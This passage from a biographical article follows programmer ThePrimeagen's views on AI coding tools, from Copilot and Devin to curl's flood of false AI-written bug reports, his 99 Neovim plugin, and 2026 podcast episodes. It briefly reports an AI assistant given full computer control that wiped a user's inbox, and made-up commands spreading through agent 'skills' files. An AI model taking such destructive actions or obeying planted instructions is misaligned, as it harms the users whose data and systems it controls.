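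His attitude to sponsors has loosened. The first he talked about was Kinesis, which makes curved, split keyboards. He says it is the only company he has approached for a sponsorship, and that he already used its keyboards and told the company he would keep using them even if it said no. For the first three years, Kinesis gave him free keyboards but no money. He admitted to Fridman that people have trouble believing a recommendation from someone with a sponsor, and said that Kinesis was really the only product he had promoted because he found it harder to stand behind anything else.

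Less than a year later, *The Standup* was advertising software to programmers. Sentry, a service that reports errors in running programs, sponsored Muratori's episode on the Amazon outage and a later interview with Cloudflare's chief technology officer. When he talked about coffee, Paulson had been glad not to be selling this kind of product, because a company may come to depend on it. An advertisement on a shared podcast is a weaker endorsement than a personal recommendation, but the difference may not matter much to listeners.

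The notes to the January 1, 2026 episode of *The Standup with ThePrimeagen* list another sponsor, CodeRabbit. It sells AI code review software, which checks a programmer's proposed changes for possible faults before a colleague approves them. A later advertisement, reproduced in Play Podcasts' *The Standup with ThePrimeagen*, promotes it to anyone tired of reviewers who reply only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The show's hosts therefore discuss AI coding tools while taking money from a company that sells one.

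## AI coding tools: early user, critic and plugin author

Paulson used AI coding tools years before a company that sells one began sponsoring his podcast. When GitHub Copilot was new, he asked for early access during a stream. Nat Friedman, then the head of GitHub, saw a clip of the request and personally sent him access. Paulson was amazed when Copilot correctly predicted an `if` statement, which runs part of a program only under a certain condition. He had never used anything like it and thought it would change programming enormously.

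Then he kept introducing bugs and couldn't work out why. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2025 that he eventually noticed he thought less critically about code when reading it than when writing it, and Copilot had turned much of his work into reading. For example, a programmer writing a loop has to decide whether it should stop at the last item or just before it. If Copilot writes the loop, the programmer can accept it without making that decision, and a loop that stops one item early looks almost the same as a correct one.

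Copilot also interfered with his planning. He often shapes a small function to suit something he expects to need about 2,000 lines later, which he compares to thinking ahead in chess. He found that he planned worse when he worked faster. He called this a skill issue, and meant it seriously, but said it was not a good reason for anyone else to avoid AI.

It isn't clear when he stopped using Copilot. On May 17, 2024, freeCodeCamp published an interview with him, with a title about why he had removed Copilot from his code editor. Ten months later, he told Fridman that he had stopped using it about six months earlier, around September 2024. He may have gone back to it for a while or misremembered the date.

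He still used AI for other things. For his streams he built Randall, an AI software engineering manager who speaks for the Twitch chat. His program sent viewers' messages to an OpenAI model as Randall's thoughts and prompted it for ten things Randall might want to say. It then had the model choose one and reword it in Randall's voice. Randall sounded as crude as the chat after too few rounds of rewriting, but too many rounds lost the original question. Paulson also wrote a tower defense game and had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, play it against one from OpenAI. Claude seemed to win during the day and OpenAI's model at night. He didn't know why, and it may have been chance.

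### Predictable work and hard skills

The Fridman interview is Paulson's most detailed account of his views on AI, but it dates from March 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. He said at the time that AI was generally good at predictable programming and bad at the rest. He found it great at TypeScript, a widely used language for web programs, and weak at Zig, a newer language with less documentation. He also thought many people misjudged which tasks were hard. He called quicksort, which may look complex to a beginner, probably the simplest thing to ask an AI for, because so many people have explained it.

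Fridman got more out of the tools. AI helped him start tasks he had been putting off, and he said that programming with it was more fun and less lonely. He had built up a large, messy collection of prompts and thought that programmers who didn't practice with AI were falling behind. Paulson asked whether anyone was falling behind if better interfaces would soon make those habits useless. Programmers once fed instructions to computers on punched cards, a skill few of them need now, and Paulson suggested that Fridman might be learning "punch card AI" just before something as different as a compiler came along.

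Fridman replied that the practice does carry over, because someone who writes many prompts learns what information a model needs and where it is likely to misinterpret a prompt, and gets better at reading code that someone else wrote. The two men were partly talking about different skills. A trick for wording a prompt may work only until the next model comes out, but programmers will need to describe problems clearly and check the answers long after that.

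Paulson was most bothered by people telling beginners that they no longer needed hard skills. He thought AI would get code wrong in a huge number of cases and, as a program grew, would alternate between bugs. People who couldn't step in would be stuck at whatever level the model had reached. He conceded that relying on AI might be a good bet for someone who expected LLMs to become vastly better than humans within a year.

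Better models have since raised that ceiling, so the bet looks less foolish than it did in 2025. His argument still applies wherever a model makes mistakes that matter, because someone has to notice them. It would no longer apply if models became so reliable that skilled people rarely found anything to correct.

Paulson was mocking people who say "the end is nigh", but he meant the end of programming as a human skill. In this discussion he gave no view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. His other worries were practical:

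- **Hidden advertising.** DeVries had suggested to him that companies might pay for a better position in a model's training data. Someone who asked for the best woodworking tools would then get a paid recommendation that didn't look like an advertisement.
- **Licenses.** Some public code carries the GPL, a license that requires people who distribute programs built from it to share their source code too. Paulson imagined a law giving companies a year to remove any AI-generated code that might derive from GPL code, and the panic that would follow.
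- **Computing power.** He doubted that there was enough for everybody to use AI heavily. In January 2026 *The Standup* spent an episode on how demand from AI had driven up the price of computer memory, according to Play Podcasts. This supports his concern about supply, although the shortage has not stopped AI coding tools from spreading.

### Will there be fewer programmers?

Paulson told Fridman that programming as a hard skill would become unnecessary at some point "way, way down the road", but refused to guess when. He was more confident about the near term, saying that every improvement in computing so far had led to more jobs. freeCodeCamp reports that in the 2024 interview he also expected AI to create more developer jobs than it destroyed.

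He reasoned that if people could program in ordinary language, more of them would do it, and they would create more software, all of which would need maintenance. He also thought English was too ambiguous for programming. People would keep making their prompts more precise until they had invented a kind of language for instructing AI, and writing in it would be programming again.

The historical argument is weaker than it sounds. Computers created far more work than they eliminated, but they also wiped out some occupations, such as calculating by hand and punching data onto cards. Programmers could do well as a group even if many of them lost their jobs. Earlier tools also left most of the programming to people, whereas coding agents do some of it. If agents can maintain software too, the amount of software could grow without requiring more programmers.

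Paulson accepted that some work would disappear. He said people who only built simple apps to store records and display them in tables had been doing something "just slightly too complicated to automate", and he compared it to assembling Lego from a set design. He hated doing similar work at Schedulicity, but he was paid for it while he was still learning. If AI does such work, beginners may find it harder to get the experience he thinks they need, even if the total number of programming jobs grows.

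He advised programmers to take on bigger projects and understand more of the system, from the user interface to the servers. They could then start one AI task on the website and another on a command-line tool, and review each result as it came back. He wasn't working this way himself in March 2025 because the agent he had tried was not good enough.

### Devin and the intern that cares

That agent was Devin, made by the company Cognition. It commits its code changes to GitHub and explains what it did. Paulson loved the idea. He wanted to give it the small bugs that a team doesn't get around to for years, work on something else, and come back to find them fixed.

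In his trials, Devin did better the more he narrowed the task. One example was a request to add a single icon to a page, place it nicely and have it print a short message when clicked. Devin did strange things when he specified too little and couldn't do the task when he specified too much. He always ended up rewriting the result, and each time decided he should have just got better at Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages. He didn't say how many attempts he made or how long they took, so his account shows only that the versions of Devin he tried didn't suit him.

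Besides the errors, Paulson was frustrated that Devin completed the task as it had interpreted the prompt and then stopped. "I want an intern that cares", he told Fridman. Such an intern might keep thinking about a finished screen and come back later to suggest a better layout. Paulson admitted that he was asking for too much and that this was getting into *Blade Runner* territory.

Fridman thought part of this was easy to imitate, since a program can repeatedly prompt a model to look for improvements to its work. The hard part is knowing when to stop, which he called taste.

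### Bug reports nobody needs

Paulson also thought AI was bad at finding bugs, and gave the example of curl, a free, widely used tool for transferring data. Its creator and maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had written an article, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, about receiving AI-written security reports that looked convincing but described flaws that did not exist.

Paulson explained how this happens with `strcpy`, a command in the C language that copies text without checking whether it will fit. Careless use of it has caused many security holes, so an AI may report it wherever it appears. But the code might look like this:

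`if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buffer)) return;`

`strcpy(buffer, name);`

The first line exits the function if the name is too long for the buffer, the space set aside for it, so the second line never runs with a name that doesn't fit and the reported flaw is impossible. A person can generate such a report in seconds, but a maintainer has to read the code to disprove it. Paulson called this "denial of attention" and expected attackers to use it to wear down the volunteers who maintain free software.

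He was right about the burden. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for curl security reports at the end of January 2026 because too many were bad. But Paulson's claim that LLMs could not analyze code beyond basic text prediction has not held up. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find a long list of possible problems in curl, which led to dozens of real fixes.

*The Standup* covered the subject that November in an episode about Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder, and FFmpeg, a free program for processing video. According to the chapter titles on Play Podcasts, the episode compared AI bug finders with older automatic checkers and discussed what, if anything, those who find bugs owe the people who maintain the code. Maintainers have to deal with every report, and a real flaw takes more work than a false one because somebody has to fix it.

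### The 99 plugin

By the start of 2026 Paulson had written his own AI tool, a Neovim plugin called 99. Walker (2026) recommended it on January 2 in *ThePrimeagen 99* as "Neovim AI agent done right".

A programmer using 99 selects a function or other code and describes what should go there. The plugin sends the request to a coding agent and replaces only the selected code with the agent's response. For example, a programmer could name a function that checks email addresses, choose its inputs, and have the agent fill in the rest. The programmer still decides that the function should exist, where it belongs and how other code will use it.

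In *The AI Agent That Neovim Deserves*, his introduction to an early version of the plugin, Paulson says he wants to test his ideal AI workflow for people who don't have "skill issues", a phrase he had used in March 2025 for his own trouble with AI. He says the plugin is meant to limit AI requests to restricted areas and tells people with more general requests to use opencode instead of Neovim. The early version supported only TypeScript and Lua, which people use to configure Neovim, and he warned that it could have severe problems. He also planned a stream for January 30 to discuss its good and bad points with viewers.

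The limit seems designed to protect the kind of planning that Copilot had disrupted. It also gives the programmer less to read after each request. But he had let bugs through even though Copilot's suggestions were often short, so small pieces help only if the programmer reads them properly. Replacing a function can also break code in files the agent never touched, for example if the function starts returning a different kind of value.

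Later versions let users give the agent more context than the selected passage. According to SourcePulse's *99 by ThePrimeagen*, users can type `@` to include a file in a request or `#` to include a set of project rules. Paulson also added search and longer tasks. He had told Fridman that "smart intelligent search" might be a good use of AI in a large program, with the model identifying the likely source of a problem and the programmer fixing it. Longer tasks depart further from the original idea because the agent makes more of the decisions.

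The early version of 99 required opencode, which comes from Paulson's terminal.shop partners Dax Raad and Adam Elmore. He also recommended opencode for general requests, which sent users to his friends' product. SourcePulse lists Claude and Cursor's agent as alternatives in the later version, so users no longer need opencode.

### AI on *The Standup* in 2026

The hosts of *The Standup* discussed AI almost every week in early 2026 and were often alarmed by how people were using it. According to Play Podcasts, a February episode covered made-up commands that were spreading across GitHub in "skills", files of instructions for AI agents. Another was about people who gave AI assistants full control of their computers, including a head of AI safety who accidentally wiped her own inbox. In March the hosts asked an AI researcher whether engineers would end up reviewing AI-generated code instead of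 writing it, the change that had bothered Paulson about Copilot.

An April 18 episode was called "What Mythos Means for Software Security", referring to Anthropic's Mythos model. Play Podcasts gives only the title, which doesn't show Paulson's opinion. Descriptions of the other episodes usually refer to the hosts as a group, so they are also weak evidence of his own views.

Some of the guests' work shows how far coding agents had come since he tried Devin. In April three people from Cloudflare described Vinext, their attempt to make software written for Next.js, a popular system for building websites, run on a different foundation. With the help of AI, an intern's half-finished prototype had grown into a project that some people were already using for live websites. Bots reviewed proposed changes, sorted bug reports and kept up with new versions of Next.js. The guests also talked about AI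 making messes and then fixing them. A week later Trash presented an iPhone app for keeping track of arguments, which he had made entirely by "vibe coding", or letting AI write the program from his descriptions.

These projects are far bigger than the single icon Paulson had requested from Devin about a year earlier. The Cloudflare bots were also doing maintenance, which counts against his prediction that more software will mean more work for programmers.

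David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails and has been a guest on *The Standup*, drew a much stronger conclusion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, he says the previous nine months brought decades of progress, and that anyone who doesn't recognize this is the one suffering from "psychosis". He was answering a common joke among programmers, who call an obsession with coding agents "AI psychosis".

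The May 22 episode of *The Standup* was about that obsession. Its guest, Elmore, builds a coding agent for a living. YouTube Summaries' *Recovering from AI psychosis* (2026) reports that he wrote most of opencode by hand through the summer of 2025 and checked every line the AI produced. In December he switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which seemed cleverer, and reviewed its code less carefully. Each task took about ten minutes, so he started others while he waited. Soon he was running four or five agents at once, each in its own copy of the project.

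This was close to what Paulson had recommended in 2025, except that Elmore was no longer reviewing the results properly. He ordered pointless rewrites, kept a laptop in the bedroom and woke at night to send more prompts. He felt productive, but he compared the occasional good result to a win on a slot machine. He later found 500 copies of the same small function in his code, and finally took five weeks off.

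Elmore had run into the same problem Paulson had with Copilot, on a much larger scale. Both are experienced programmers who let bad code through when a tool produced it faster than they were willing to read it. But Elmore went back to agents after his break, and his team of 20 developers now chooses OpenAI's models by default.

In 2025, Paulson had asked whether better tools would make people's AI habits useless. Elmore's habit of juggling several agents lasted only a few months. Newer models answer so quickly that he no longer feels the need to start another task while he waits, so he now runs one agent at a time. He also reads its changes again, and checking code was one of the skills Fridman had expected to last.

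The host who introduced the episode, apparently Paulson, guessed that many listeners were in the same state without realizing it. The group joked about adding a warning to opencode that would appear when a user's agents had been running for more than 24 hours, or when the user's friends voted to switch it on. By the end they were taking the idea seriously.
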